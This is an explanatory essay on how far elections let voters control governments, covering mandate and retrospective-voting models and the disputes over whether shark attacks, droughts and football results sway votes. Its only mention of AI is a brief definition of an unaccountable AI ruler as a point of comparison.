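# How weakly do elections let voters control governments, and does that narrow the gap with unaccountable AI rule?

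## How are elections meant to give voters control over a government?

Electoral control is the power of voters, through elections, to change what a government does or who governs. Democracies base much of their claim to rule on this power, but many political scientists think that voters have less of it than people suppose. If they are right, it is unclear how far elected governments differ from a ruler nobody elected. Przeworski, Stokes and Manin point out in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* that elected representatives decide how long children must go to school, how much people pay in tax and which countries they go to war with. Representatives also coerce citizens to comply. A king or a junta does the same, and so would an unaccountable AI ruler, meaning an AI system whose decisions bind people who have no regular, peaceful means of removing it.

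Two classic accounts describe how voting could give voters control over a government. In one, voters choose a programme and the winner carries it out. In the other, voters keep or dismiss the government based on how things have gone.

### Choosing a programme

The programme account is known as the mandate. As Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999) describe it in *Elections and Representation*, parties make proposals during the campaign and explain how these would affect people's welfare, and citizens decide which proposals they want and which politicians to entrust with them.

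The economist Anthony Downs made the idea precise in 1957. In his model, all possible policies lie on a line and each voter backs the party nearest to his or her favourite point. Suppose five voters want tax rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. A party that proposes 30 beats a party that proposes either 20 or 40 by three votes to two. Two parties that want to win will therefore both propose 30, the rate the middle or "median" voter wants, and the voters get 30 whoever wins. This would be a strong kind of control, since voters would not have to remove a government to get that policy.

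Choosing between platforms gives voters control only if winners keep their promises, and Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, sees no good reason why they should. Politicians in office may want something other than what they proposed. The next election need not make them keep their promises either. If a challenger can always make a more attractive promise, an incumbent who expects to lose anyway may as well pursue private interests in the meantime. Voters who understand this will not take platforms seriously.

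Politics also has more than one dimension, so there may be no programme that a majority prefers to each of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet explored this problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose Anne ranks three programmes X, Y, Z; Ben ranks them Y, Z, X; and Carla ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Whichever programme wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative, so it is hard to say what the voters' mandate was. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of collective choice that meets a few reasonable-sounding conditions has a similar problem.

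Achen and Bartels (2016), in *Democracy for Realists*, the fullest statement of the sceptical case, consider whether discussion could remove the cycle by bringing people to see an issue along a single line. Christian List and colleagues found some support for this in "deliberative polls", in which ordinary citizens meet to talk an issue through. On a variety of issues, participants were somewhat more likely afterwards to hold opinions that fit on one line. Achen and Bartels answer that people must still settle which line to use, and that this choice, which is arbitrary from the majority's point of view, shapes the result. They are right about that, but cycles don't always occur, and the median result still holds where opinion does run from left to right.

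The objection about voters is probably the more serious one. A voter with no settled view on the tax rate cannot give a government a mandate on it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that most Americans' political opinions were thin and disorganised and did not form an ideology. Achen and Bartels judge that the half century of research since has, if anything, strengthened his finding.

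### Judging a record

Retrospective voting means voting for or against incumbents based on how things have gone under them, instead of on their promises. This requires much less of voters. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 1981 that voters don't need to know a government's economic or foreign policy in any detail to see that something is wrong when people have lost their jobs in a recession or sons have died in a distant war. Governments stay free to try things, knowing that voters will judge the results.

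Elections are meant to make governments accountable to voters in the sense that Fearon (1999) defines in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*. Person A is accountable to person B if A is obliged to act on B's behalf and B can reward or punish A for how A does so. Employees are accountable to employers in this way, and chief executives to their boards.

Elections can give voters control through sanctioning and selection. Sanctioning gives officials a reason to perform because they fear losing office. Selection replaces bad officials with better ones, whatever incentives officials face. James Madison included both aims in *Federalist* 57, writing that a constitution should find wise and virtuous rulers and then take precautions to keep them virtuous while in office.

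### Control through fear of losing office

The logic of sanctioning fits in one line. The game in *Influence over Elected Officials* (2019), a set of university lecture slides, sets the benefit of holding office against the cost of effort, and in the simplest case an official makes the effort if

(chance of re-election after a good record − chance of re-election after a bad record) × value of office > cost of effort.

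Suppose holding office is worth 100 to an official, and governing well means giving up something worth 10. If the official has a 60 per cent chance of re-election after a good record and a 40 per cent chance after a bad one, governing well raises the chance by 20 points. That gain is worth 20, so the official governs well. If the chances are 52 and 47 per cent, the gain is worth only 5, and the official does not bother. The incentive depends only on the gap between the two chances, so a politician in a safe seat with a 95 per cent chance after a good record and a 90 per cent chance after a bad one has as little reason to try as one who is almost sure to lose. What the official gives up may be time, but as Achen and Bartels note, it may also be graft, an ideological goal, or the good opinion of future historians.

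The economist Robert Barro published the founding model of this kind in 1973. As Ferejohn describes it, voters see exactly what officials do, so they can demand just enough effort to leave an official indifferent between staying and going. This control fails in the last term, because an official who cannot run again has nothing to fear from voters. Voters who foresee this will refuse to elect anyone to a last term, which in effect makes the term before it the last. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier term, back to the first. Barro suggested that parties could prevent this by offering future appointments to officials who behave well to the end. Ferejohn instead assumes that the game never ends, on the grounds that parties outlive their politicians.

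Ferejohn's more important change was to hide officials' effort from voters. The official sees whether circumstances are good or bad, then chooses how hard to work. Voters see only the result, which is the circumstances multiplied by the effort. The best they can do is set a bar and re-elect any official who clears it. If the bar is 12 and circumstances are worth 6, an effort of 2 is enough. If circumstances are worth 2, the official needs an effort of 6, and will do nothing if office isn't worth that much effort. So officials coast in easy times and give up in the hardest ones. Voters can reduce the coasting by raising the bar, but then officials give up more often. The greater the officials' advantage in information, the more of the benefits of office they can keep for themselves.

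Ferejohn's paper also finds that an official's behaviour depends heavily on the chance of returning to office after a defeat, since losing matters less to someone who will soon return. It further finds that control drops sharply when voters differ among themselves. If each group judges the government only by its own welfare, the incumbent can play the groups off against each other. To keep control, voters must agree on a common yardstick, such as the state of the whole economy.

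Elections motivate officials less when results depend partly on luck. The inequality above assumes that effort always produces a good record and idleness a bad one. But Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos point out in *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (2023) that when inflation or unemployment is high, voters cannot easily tell whether the politician mismanaged things or outside forces were to blame. Suppose that effort leads to a good record 70 per cent of the time and idleness 40 per cent of the time. Effort then raises the chance of a good record by only 30 points. With the same 20-point gap in re-election as before, effort is worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, and the official who used to try no longer does. Voters would have to widen the gap beyond 33 points to get any effort. If luck matters even more and the figures are 55 and 50 per cent, no gap is wide enough, because even certain re-election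 after a good record and certain defeat after a bad one would make effort worth only 5.

Achen and Bartels get the same pattern from a more general model, in which voters' well-being is the sum of the official's effort and a random term, luck. Even when voters set the best possible bar for re-election, the effort they get is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation of luck, up to a ceiling of 1. Below that ceiling, doubling the standard deviation halves the effort. The loss comes entirely from voters being unable to tell effort from luck.

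### Control through choosing better people

Selection could work even on politicians who never think about re-election. Suppose that half of all politicians are good at governing, and that good ones get good outcomes 70 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent. Out of 100 incumbents, 35 good ones and 20 bad ones would then get good outcomes. A voter who sees a good outcome should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the incumbent is good from 50 per cent to 35 out of 55, or about 64 per cent. After a bad outcome, the estimate should fall to about 33 per cent. Both figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

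If luck narrows the difference, so that good politicians get good outcomes 55 per cent of the time and bad ones 50 per cent, the voter learns almost nothing from a good outcome. By the same calculation, it raises the chance that the politician is good from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent.

The difference grows over time if voters keep every incumbent with a good outcome and replace the others with newcomers who are as likely to be good as bad. With the 70 and 40 figures, the share of good officials rises from 50 to 57.5 per cent after one election and eventually settles at two thirds. With 55 and 50, it settles at about 53 per cent, which is hardly better than choosing at random. A longer record gives voters more information. Two good terms in a row raise the chance that the incumbent is good to about 75 per cent in the first case, but only to 55 in the second. For this reason, Achen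 and Bartels hold that a sensible voter whose rulers' abilities stay constant would judge a government by its average record over all its years in office, not just the latest.

Sanctioning and selection can conflict. If all politicians are alike, as Ferejohn assumes, a voter's threat to dismiss a poor performer is believable, because the replacement will be just as good and the voter loses nothing by carrying it out. Once politicians differ, a voter who looks ahead will want the better one, whether or not the incumbent deserves punishment. Fearon concluded that any such difference gives voters reason to focus entirely on picking the best type. Fear of dismissal then keeps officials in line only to the extent that a bad record makes them look like bad politicians. Reed (1994), in *A Retrospective Voting Model With Heterogeneous Politicians*, found that voters will usually have to trade off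 getting the most out of a given politician against making sure that only the best ones stay.

More voter control is not always better. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* compares officials who face re-election with those who do not. Re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials, but it may also lead them to pander to public opinion and give too little weight to the welfare of minorities. Most democracies seem to accept some version of this tradeoff, since at least some of their judges do not face election.

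### The realist thesis

Achen and Bartels (2017) think that neither account describes real elections. Their view, democratic realism, is that elections do not make governments carry out the considered wishes of voters. They reject the "folk theory" of democracy, in which ordinary people have preferences about what government should do and choose leaders who will do it, or decide directly in a referendum, so that majority wishes become policy. The folk theory also holds that this process gives a government its legitimacy, meaning its moral right to make and enforce decisions. Achen and Bartels argue that most citizens pay little attention to politics and vote out of social identity and party loyalty, often taking their opinions on policy from the party they already support. As Achen said in Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy*, "Ideas flow downward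 to the people." They think retrospective voting fails to save the folk theory because voters punish or reward incumbents for events the incumbents could neither cause nor prevent, such as droughts and shark attacks, a pattern they call blind retrospection. When parties are evenly matched, this makes the result close to a coin toss.

Blind retrospection adds to the luck in the worked examples. Some noise is unavoidable, because nobody can fully separate a finance minister's work from the effects of the world economy. But a voter who counts a drought against the government adds noise that a more careful voter could have left out, and it weakens sanctioning and selection in the same way. Much of the statistical debate over whether voters really do this depends on placebo tests, which run the same analysis where the supposed cause was absent to see how often chance produces the same result.

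The thesis has limits. Sanctioning works through what officials expect, so it might survive a good deal of foolishness among voters as long as politicians believe that a bad record will cost them votes. Mendelberg (2018), in *From the Folk Theory to Symbolic Politics*, an essay broadly on the realists' side, mentions this defence but sets it aside because it gives up on the public. That is a fair complaint from someone who wants citizens to be at the heart of democracy, but it matters less if the question is only whether facing an election makes officials behave better. Achen and Bartels also do not want to abolish elections. Carrol, in a 2017 *Book Review*, notes that they still regard democracy as far superior to the alternatives.

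### What counts as control

Some of the dispute comes from confusing influence with control. Control is narrower. To have it in the full sense, voters must be able to use their effect on government for their own ends. Voters who dismiss a government over a drought have influenced who governs, perhaps with large effects on policy, but they have not steered the government. Realists who say that voters do not control policy are not denying that elections affect it.

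A government can also have responsiveness without congruence, or congruence without responsiveness. Responsiveness is how much more likely a policy is to be adopted as public support for it rises. Congruence is how often policy matches what the majority wants, whatever the reason. Suppose a government adopts 20 per cent of the policies that 30 per cent of the public favours, and 40 per cent of those that 70 per cent favours. It is responsive, since the higher support doubles a policy's chances, but it still turns down most of what large majorities want. An absolute ruler who happened to share the majority's preferences would have perfect congruence but no responsiveness, because nothing would oblige that ruler to change policy if public opinion changed.

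A government can also respond to some people and not to others. To study this, researchers look for a preference gap, a difference between two groups' support for a policy, usually of more than 10 percentage points. They need this gap because when rich and poor people want the same thing, researchers can't tell which group the government is responding to.

Achen and Bartels compared the votes that members of the American House of Representatives cast in 2011–2013 with opinion in their districts. Members showed some responsiveness, since within each party those from more conservative districts voted somewhat more conservatively. But a Republican and a Democrat from districts with identical opinion voted very far apart, so they cannot both have been congruent with their constituents. Voters also did not reliably elect the candidate whose views were closer to theirs. In 2010, Republicans won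 46 per cent of the moderately liberal districts, and Democrats won 25 per cent of the moderately conservative ones.

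## Do voters punish governments for sharks, droughts and football results?

Blind retrospection is hard to prove in ordinary times, because governments usually have some influence on events. A voter who turns against the government when unemployment rises may be right to do so. Achen and Bartels therefore looked for misfortunes that no government could have caused. They studied a century of droughts and floods and, most famously, a run of shark attacks in New Jersey in 1916. Other researchers have looked at tornadoes and football matches. If voters do punish governments for such things, they can't be very good at telling effort from luck.

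### The shark attacks of 1916

In the summer of 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey, one each at the seaside towns of Beach Haven and Spring Lake and two in a river at Matawan, away from the beaches. Most scientists then believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, and the deaths made news at home and abroad. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, a reply to their critics, Achen and Bartels (2018) report that resorts along the shore had about three quarters of their rooms empty on some of the best beach days of July. The town of Wildwood offered $1,000 to anyone who killed a man-eating shark, and a local congressman sought $5,000 of federal money to help exterminate the sharks. People blamed President Woodrow Wilson, who was seeking re-election that November, for not solving the problem.

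If the sharks reduced Wilson's vote, his support should have fallen along the shore compared with the rest of the state. Achen and Bartels tested this in *Democracy for Realists* with a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others fixed. They compared four "beach" counties (Atlantic, Cape May, Monmouth and Ocean) with sixteen others, allowing for Wilson's vote in 1912 and for whether a county belonged to a northern group with many immigrants and, in their account, strong political machines. These machines were party organisations that gave immigrants jobs and help and expected their votes. Achen and Bartels left out Essex County, for reasons that became part of the dispute.

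Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, the main critique, reproduced the result almost exactly before taking it apart. In percentage points, the equation is roughly

Wilson's vote share in a county in 1916 equals 4.6 percentage points plus 0.945 times his 1912 share, minus 5.6 points if it was a machine county and minus 3.2 points if it was a beach county.

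For a county without a political machine that gave Wilson 45 per cent in 1912, the equation predicts 47.1 per cent for 1916 if the county is inland and 43.9 per cent if it is on the shore. The estimated loss of 3.2 points has a standard error of 1.0, which measures how far chance typically throws an estimate off. With that standard error, a gap this large would appear less than 1 per cent of the time if the shore had nothing to do with the vote. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that chance is below 5 per cent.

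### Did other shark attacks cost presidents votes?

Fowler and Hall first looked beyond New Jersey, collecting all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and county results for every presidential election in that period. They compared each county's vote after an attack with its normal vote and with the rest of the state in the same election. On average, the president's party lost half a percentage point after an attack, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the data are consistent with no effect.

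They also tried counting the number of attacks, using only election-year attacks, using only presidents standing again, and treating a state's whole coast as affected. Of the ten estimates, six were negative and four positive, and none was as large as one point. Only one was statistically significant, which means little because ten independent tests of a non-existent effect would produce at least one "significant" result about 40 per cent of the time. In eleven cases, as in 1916, the attack came in an election year when the president was running for re-election. In these cases the president's party did 0.9 points better in the counties attacked, although this too could easily be chance.

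Achen and Bartels reply that they never claimed that shark attacks in general influence presidential elections. The 1916 attacks mattered because they destroyed a season's income and people explicitly blamed the president. Achen and Bartels suspect that the vast majority of the other 96 attacks had neither effect. They are probably right, since a death off a beach with no hotels gives few people a reason to blame the president.

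The reply makes the theory harder to test, though. Achen and Bartels had also found that voters did not punish incumbents for locust plagues or the Spanish flu. They criticised voters for this too, because a rational electorate could reasonably have held its leaders accountable. Fowler and Hall object that a test can't be compelling if any result would support the same conclusion. Achen and Bartels answer that nobody had blamed the incumbents in those cases, so their theory predicted no punishment. That is consistent, but it would be more persuasive if someone had sorted the 97 attacks by lost income and public blame before looking at the votes. So far the debate has stayed with New Jersey. *Beaches or Boarding?*, published in *American Politics Research* in 2026, returns to the 1916 case and to the tourist trade that links the attacks to the vote.

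### The choice of counties

Any regression on 20 counties involves choices, and Fowler and Hall changed these one at a time.

| Change to the original analysis | Estimated effect on Wilson's vote (points) | Significant at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.2 | Yes |
| Put Essex County back in | −3.4 | Yes |
| Count only the two counties where people died | −2.8 | No |
| Count every county on the coast | −2.1 | No |
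| Ignore political machines | −2.3 | No |
| Use a list of machine counties from the 1960s | −2.1 | No |

They then ran all 396 combinations of these and similar choices. The estimated loss was smaller than the original in 91 per cent of them and not statistically significant in 74 per cent. They worry that researchers who have many reasonable options, and who would publish only a striking result, will often find one by accident. They do not accuse Achen and Bartels of bad faith.

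Achen and Bartels defend leaving out Essex County by pointing to New Jersey's political history. Wilson had won the governorship in 1910 with the help of the Democratic bosses and had then turned on them. Jim Smith, the boss of Essex County, was the only county leader who worked to deny Wilson the presidency in 1912. Wilson's 1912 vote in Essex was therefore a poor baseline for 1916, by which time he had lost control of the party elsewhere too. A standard statistical test also identifies Essex as an outlier (p < 0.002). The exclusion hardly matters, since including Essex makes the estimated shark effect slightly larger.

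Their other objections are stronger. Counting the whole coast includes Hudson County, whose waterfront was docks and warehouses, with no summer visitors to lose. Using a list of political machines from the 1960s ignores half a century of change in the cities. Achen and Bartels tried replacements that they thought a sensible historian might choose, such as each county's share of immigrants, or a group of six urban counties where immigrants were concentrated. They also varied how they allowed for 1912 and how heavily they weighted large counties. The estimated loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points, and all but two of the estimates were significant at the 5 per cent level.

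Achen and Bartels have the stronger case on this point. Many of the 396 combinations describe New Jersey in 1916 poorly, and running a bad model many times doesn't improve it. Still, a researcher who has already seen the votes can often find a historical reason for the choice that works best. The county data establish that Wilson did roughly two to three and a half points worse on the shore than one would expect from 1912, but they can't establish why.

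### The towns of Ocean County

Achen and Bartels compared Ocean County's beach towns, which sit on two thin strips of land, with similar towns a few miles away on the mainland. The two groups had voted alike in 1912. In 1916 Wilson's vote fell much further in the beach towns, by 12.8 points in Fowler and Hall's reproduction. Wilson also lost more than 8 points in each of the two seaside towns where a shark had killed someone.

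Spring Lake and Beach Haven had fewer than 300 voters each, and the Ocean County comparison used four beach towns and ten others. Fowler and Hall show that two small towns produced most of the gap. They also point out that Wilson gained votes in Matawan, where the other two victims died, although Achen and Bartels had excluded Matawan because it was not a beach community.

Much of the dispute concerns one town, Seaside Park. Achen and Bartels left it out because they believed it had split in two between the elections. Fowler and Hall checked the record of boundary changes and found that the new borough next door, Seaside Heights, had taken its land from two other townships. When they put Seaside Park back, the gap shrank from 12.8 points to 5.6 and was no longer statistically significant. When they dropped the towns whose boundaries really had changed, the gap shrank to 2.9 points.

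Achen and Bartels accept the point about the land but argue that what matters is where the residents of Seaside Heights voted in 1912. By law they belonged to Berkeley Township, whose only polling place was at Bayville on the mainland. No road bridge crossed the bay until October 1914, so a resident would have needed two trains to cover more than 11 miles, then a wait for the trains home. Residents collected their post, shopped and sent their children to school in Seaside Park, so Achen and Bartels infer that they voted there too. When Seaside Heights became a borough in 1913, the legislature told Berkeley to draw up a list of its voters, which suggests that Berkeley did not already have one.

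The election returns fit this account. In 1913 Seaside Heights voted nearly 60 per cent Republican in the race for governor. The Democratic share in Seaside Park jumped by 10 points that year, while the share in the whole county rose only from 38.5 to 38.8 per cent. The number of votes cast in Seaside Park also fell, although the population was growing. These changes make sense if a group of mostly Republican voters had just left the town's count. The evidence is convincing, and leaving Seaside Park out looks right.

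That supports the Ocean County result but not the wider claim. Fowler and Hall repeated the comparison for all 67 towns in the four beach counties and found that Wilson did 0.4 points better in the beach towns, with a standard error of 1.0. Achen and Bartels doubt that their critics sorted these towns properly. Neptune Township, for instance, touched the sea only at a teetotal Methodist campground that put off most holidaymakers. But they offer no corrected estimate of their own. Until someone produces one for the other three counties, the evidence for a large drop is limited to a few hundred voters in Ocean County.

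### What the placebo tests do to the evidence

Fowler and Hall's most damaging test excludes New Jersey and its sharks. They took the 20 states with both coastal and inland counties and kept the 593 state results from presidential elections with no fatal shark attack in that cycle or the one before. For each, they tested whether the vote had changed differently in coastal and inland counties since the previous election, much as Achen and Bartels had done for 1916. Because no shark had killed anyone, any apparent "shark effect" had to have another cause.

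In 187 of the 593 placebo tests (32 per cent), the estimate was larger than 3.2 points in one direction or the other. In 161 (27 per cent), it was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, whereas trustworthy standard errors would have made about 5 per cent of the tests significant. The excess was proportionally largest at the strictest threshold, the 1 per cent level, where 15 per cent of the tests were significant.

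The ordinary formula understates the noise because it treats counties on the same coast as independent, which would make their peculiarities mostly cancel out. Suppose each county's vote moves by about 2 points for purely local reasons. Averaging four beach counties reduces that to about 1 point of noise (2 divided by the square root of 4), close to the standard error Achen and Bartels reported. Now suppose the whole coast also shares a swing of about 3 points in a typical election, perhaps because of a trade policy or a popular local politician. Averaging doesn't remove a shared swing, so the total noise is the square root of 1² + 3², or about 3.2 points. An estimate of 3.2 points is then the same size as the noise instead of three times as large, and chance would produce one that large about a third of the time.

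Those inputs are invented, but the real placebo tests led to the same conclusion. Fowler and Hall conclude that a gap like New Jersey's would appear about 32 per cent of the time without any shark effect, not 1 per cent. The published article kept this finding.

Achen and Bartels find the placebo tests unfair. They say it is no surprise that the Gulf coast of Texas votes differently from inland Texas, or New York City from upstate New York, and that such differences show only that many things influence elections. They argue that critics who think something other than the shark attacks changed the vote on the Jersey Shore in 1916 should say what it was. They also note that the 20 states differ greatly in how many coastal counties they have, and that the tests ignore the politics of each state.

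Some of this is fair. New Jersey's 1916 results closely followed those of 1912, and a test that pools Texas, New York and every other coastal state may exaggerate how much the Jersey Shore's vote normally shifts. But critics can show that coastal votes often shift without knowing the cause. The claim that chance would produce this gap less than one time in a hundred depends on an assumption about how coastal areas vote, and the placebo tests show that the assumption is false. By Achen and Bartels's own estimate, a statistically significant drop along the shore would appear about one time in seven without any sharks, well above the usual threshold of one in twenty. Sharks may well have reduced Wilson's vote in 1916, but we can't separate their effect from that of whatever else happened there that year using a single election on a single shore.

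### A century of droughts and floods

Achen and Bartels also argue that their critics measure the wrong proportion. Fowler and Hall ask what share of irrelevant events influence elections, which is plainly small, but Achen and Bartels are interested in the share of elections that at least one such event influences. The second share can be much larger. If only one irrelevant event in fifty moved voters, but fifty such events came before each election, at least one would affect the vote in about 64 per cent of elections.

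The logic is sound and the question matters for electoral control, but one summer of shark attacks in New Jersey is not enough to answer it. Answering it requires evidence about events that happen often and hurt many people, so Achen and Bartels turned to the weather. They compared presidential voting in the American states with droughts and wet spells over the whole twentieth century, reasoning that serious droughts and floods cause real distress, especially where people live by farming and ranching. The effect varied a good deal between elections, but they concluded that voters "punish most of the time".

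They estimated that in the 2000 presidential election, 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore, the candidate of the party in power, because their states were too dry or too wet, and that this cost him seven states. That is about 2.7 per cent of the roughly 105 million people who voted. Gore lost Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so if the estimate is even roughly right, the weather changed who became president.

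That condition now looks more doubtful. Matthew Graham, Gregory Huber, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Hyunjung Mo used open-science methods to re-examine three prominent studies of irrelevant events: this one, and studies of tornadoes and college football that Malhotra had co-written. They published their analysis plan in advance so that they could not pick the most convenient result afterwards. Each study held up well in some respects and badly in others. They noted that they could have debunked any of the three by searching for unfavourable ways to analyse the data, and that reporting everything had forced them to accept a more complicated picture.

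The replication does not seem to have strongly supported the drought result. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, say Graham and colleagues found the sport results the most robust in this literature. Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes, who have disputed the football finding for years, go further in a post on The Journal of Politics' blog, *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*. They take the replication as a sign that the published results on droughts, floods and tornadoes are false positives or overestimates.

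The lesson of the placebo tests also applies to droughts. A drought covers many neighbouring states at once, and neighbouring states often swing together for reasons unrelated to rain. A hundred years of data help, because a coincidence in one election is unlikely to repeat itself in the next twenty, but they help less with a claim about a single year. The finding that bad weather loses the president's party some votes on average is more credible than the shark result and may be true. The figure of 2.8 million votes is much less credible.

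Even strong evidence that voters punish governments for droughts would not prove that they are foolish. Governments can't make it rain, but they can help farmers or fail to, and a sensible voter might care about that. Governments aren't expected to respond to football results, so these are the cleanest test of blind retrospection.

### College football

Healy, Malhotra and Mo's 2010 study found that a win for the local college football team in the ten days before an election gave the incumbent an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote, according to the abstract as quoted on the blog Computational Legal Studies. The study used data from 1964 to 2006 on elections for president, governor and senator. Chance plays a large part in who wins a game, no government influences the result, and nobody expects a government to respond to it, so any effect on votes must come through voters' moods.

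Fowler and Montagnes accepted the design but suspected that the result was a fluke. Few people would have expected it beforehand, the test could not reliably detect small effects, and a finding of no effect would probably have gone unpublished. They could not rerun 50 years of football, so in 2015 they tested four other predictions that should hold if the finding were real, and none did. The effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, stronger in the team's home county than elsewhere in the state, and stronger when the incumbent is personally on the ballot. Professional football should also have a similar effect.

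Achen and Bartels say that analyses using other designs and data have repeatedly undermined this critique. One that they cite, published by Michael Miller in 2013, found that winning professional sports teams helped American mayors win re-election, and that this effect was larger than that of changes in unemployment. An effect that large is surprising, and a sceptic would see its size as a reason for doubt.

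Müller and Kneafsey tested whether sports results affect votes in Ireland. Gaelic football and hurling are amateur games in which counties play each other, and county lines largely match the constituencies. The national championships sell around 1.5 million tickets a year in a country of about 4.9 million people. Müller and Kneafsey matched match results to the votes of individual candidates in general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019. Wins and losses made no systematic difference to the votes of sitting members or candidates from governing parties. They also used two national surveys, from 2002 and 2007, during which counties played 135 championship games. People interviewed shortly after their county's match held much the same views of the prime minister and of their preferred party as people interviewed shortly before it, whatever the score.

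Müller and Kneafsey chose Ireland because it should have been an especially likely place to find an effect. In The Loop's *Sport and politics do mix, but match results don't swing elections*, they suggest that Irish voters don't need to rely on their mood because they know a lot about politics and often meet their politicians. This may be true, but it weakens the test. If Irish institutions protect voters from irrelevant events, the Irish result is little evidence about Americans, whose institutions are different. The safer conclusion is that a strong attachment to a team isn't enough by itself for match results to change how people vote.

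### The football replication and the argument that followed

Graham and colleagues reexamined the American football claim with more data, covering elections from 1980 to 2016. The estimates were weaker, but most still pointed in the expected direction, and the researchers judged the evidence broadly supportive of the original claim.

Fowler and Montagnes thought the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Most of the data came from the original study, so a fluke there would carry over into the new estimate. For example, a first study with 1,000 observations might find an effect of 1.6 points by luck when the true effect is zero. If a second team adds 400 observations that show an effect of −0.2, the pooled estimate is about 1.1 points. That looks like a somewhat weaker confirmation, although the new observations don't support the claim at all. In simulations, Fowler and Montagnes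 found that the replication looked much as it would if the original result had been a fluke. Most estimates from the new elections alone went in the wrong direction, and the new data were strong enough to rule out an effect as large as the original.

In their reply, *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, Graham and colleagues agree that the evidence is weaker than earlier research had suggested but say that the critics overstate how much weaker. They prefer to use all the available data and to concentrate on the tests with the best theoretical motive rather than run a large number of them. They also say that Fowler and Montagnes drew the line between old and new elections in the wrong place. The original study had controlled for betting odds, which show whether a win was a surprise, only from 1985 onwards. Graham and colleagues had odds for 1980 to 1984 and wanted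 to count those years as new.

Fowler and Montagnes reply that these elections were already in the original data, and that adding a control variable doesn't make them new data. If luck inflated the estimate that left out the odds, it probably inflated the one that included them too. They also found that the plan Graham and colleagues had written in advance called 1980–1984 "in-sample election cycles". The same plan had listed the large number of tests as theoretically relevant.

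Both sides have a reasonable point about pooling. Using all the data gives the best estimate of the effect's size if there is no reason to distrust the first study, but testing whether that study was a fluke requires looking at the new data separately. Fowler and Montagnes were asking whether it was a fluke, and on that question they are right. A decade of extra elections is not much evidence, so a small football effect remains possible, but an effect of 1.6 points looks unlikely.

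### Small effects and close elections

In *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes*, the statistician Andrew Gelman dislikes the phrase "false positive" because it implies an effect of exactly zero. A football result probably changes a few votes somewhere. Gelman expects such effects to be small or, when they aren't small, to vary too much for an average to reveal them. Fowler agreed in the comments.

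Gelman also argues that if football and sharks each moved elections substantially, many other things should too. If twenty such unrelated events before each election each moved the vote by 1.6 points, at random for or against the incumbent, together they would typically shift the result by about 7 points (1.6 times the square root of 20). That is much more than the vote in most American states has moved between recent presidential elections, even before counting the effects of the economy, the candidates or anything else. With twenty effects of 0.3 points each, the typical shift would be about 1.3 points, which is plausible.

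A shift of that size can still change who governs. This is the strongest version of Achen and Bartels's point about the share of elections, and the replications don't refute it. In a contest as close as Florida in 2000, a drought could decide the result, but so could a badly designed ballot paper or rain on polling day. Something trivial can decide a near tie without any great failure of judgement by voters.

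For a politician deciding whether to govern well, the size of these vote shifts matters more than their cause. If a good record is worth five points at the polls, and sharks, weather and football together add or subtract one or two, the politician still has good reason to protect that record. The damage would be far greater if voters also credited or blamed governments for income changes they didn't cause, because incomes move many more votes than sharks do.

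## Do voters judge governments well on the economy and on disaster relief?

Governments have some effect on people's incomes, and they decide how much help a flooded town gets. Voters who judge a government on these things are doing roughly what retrospective voting requires. This gives them more control if they look at the government's whole record and allow for luck.

### The last year of the term

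Incumbents generally do better when incomes are growing. Bartels (2007), in *Partisan Biases in Economic Accountability*, asked which years of growth matter, using the fourteen American presidential elections from 1952 to 2004. He compared the popular-vote margin of the president's party with growth in real disposable income per person (income after tax and inflation). Each extra percentage point of growth over the second, third and fourth years of the term was associated with a margin about 1.4 points higher. He left out the first year because a new president's policies have had little time to work.

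Growth in the election year alone predicted the results better, and each point of growth was associated with about 3.6 points of margin. When Bartels included the three years separately, growth in the third year seemed to count about half as much as growth in the fourth, though the estimate was imprecise. Growth in the second year had no effect. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels argue that voters respond to income growth in the last months before an election and largely ignore the rest of the term.

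Suppose incomes grow by 3 per cent in each of the first three years of one president's term and by 1 per cent in the last. Under another president, they don't grow for three years and then grow by 3 per cent. Over the full term, incomes rise by about 10 per cent under the first president and 3 per cent under the second. By Bartels's election-year estimate, the second president's party would still have a vote margin about 7 points better than the first's.

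Voters who look only at the last year are worse at telling good governments from bad, because luck affects one year's growth more than the average over a whole term. Suppose a good government adds one point a year to income growth compared with a bad one, while luck, which follows a bell curve, moves growth by about 2 points in a typical year and by about 1 point in a four-year average. Suppose also that voters approve of a government if growth is above the midpoint between what good and bad governments achieve on average. If they judge the four-year average, they approve of a good government 69 per cent of the time and a bad one 31 per cent. If they judge only the last year, they approve of a good government 60 per cent of the time and a bad one 40 per cent.

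Achen and Bartels's earlier paper *Musical Chairs* directly tested whether voters select good economic managers. If they do, growth should be faster after they re-elect the incumbent party than after they dismiss it. According to a passage quoted on the blog Bet On It, the relationship between re-election and later growth was slightly negative, and more so with control variables added. There have been too few presidential elections to rule out a modest benefit, but the result doesn't support one.

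Voters' short memories also give presidents a reason to save good news for the end of their terms. The political scientist Edward Tufte warned in 1978 of "myopic policies for myopic voters". His best example was Richard Nixon, who in 1972 tried to manipulate many parts of the economy, from the money supply to the timing of pension increases. Later researchers found only patchy evidence of economic cycles timed to elections, probably because presidents can't time an economy very well.

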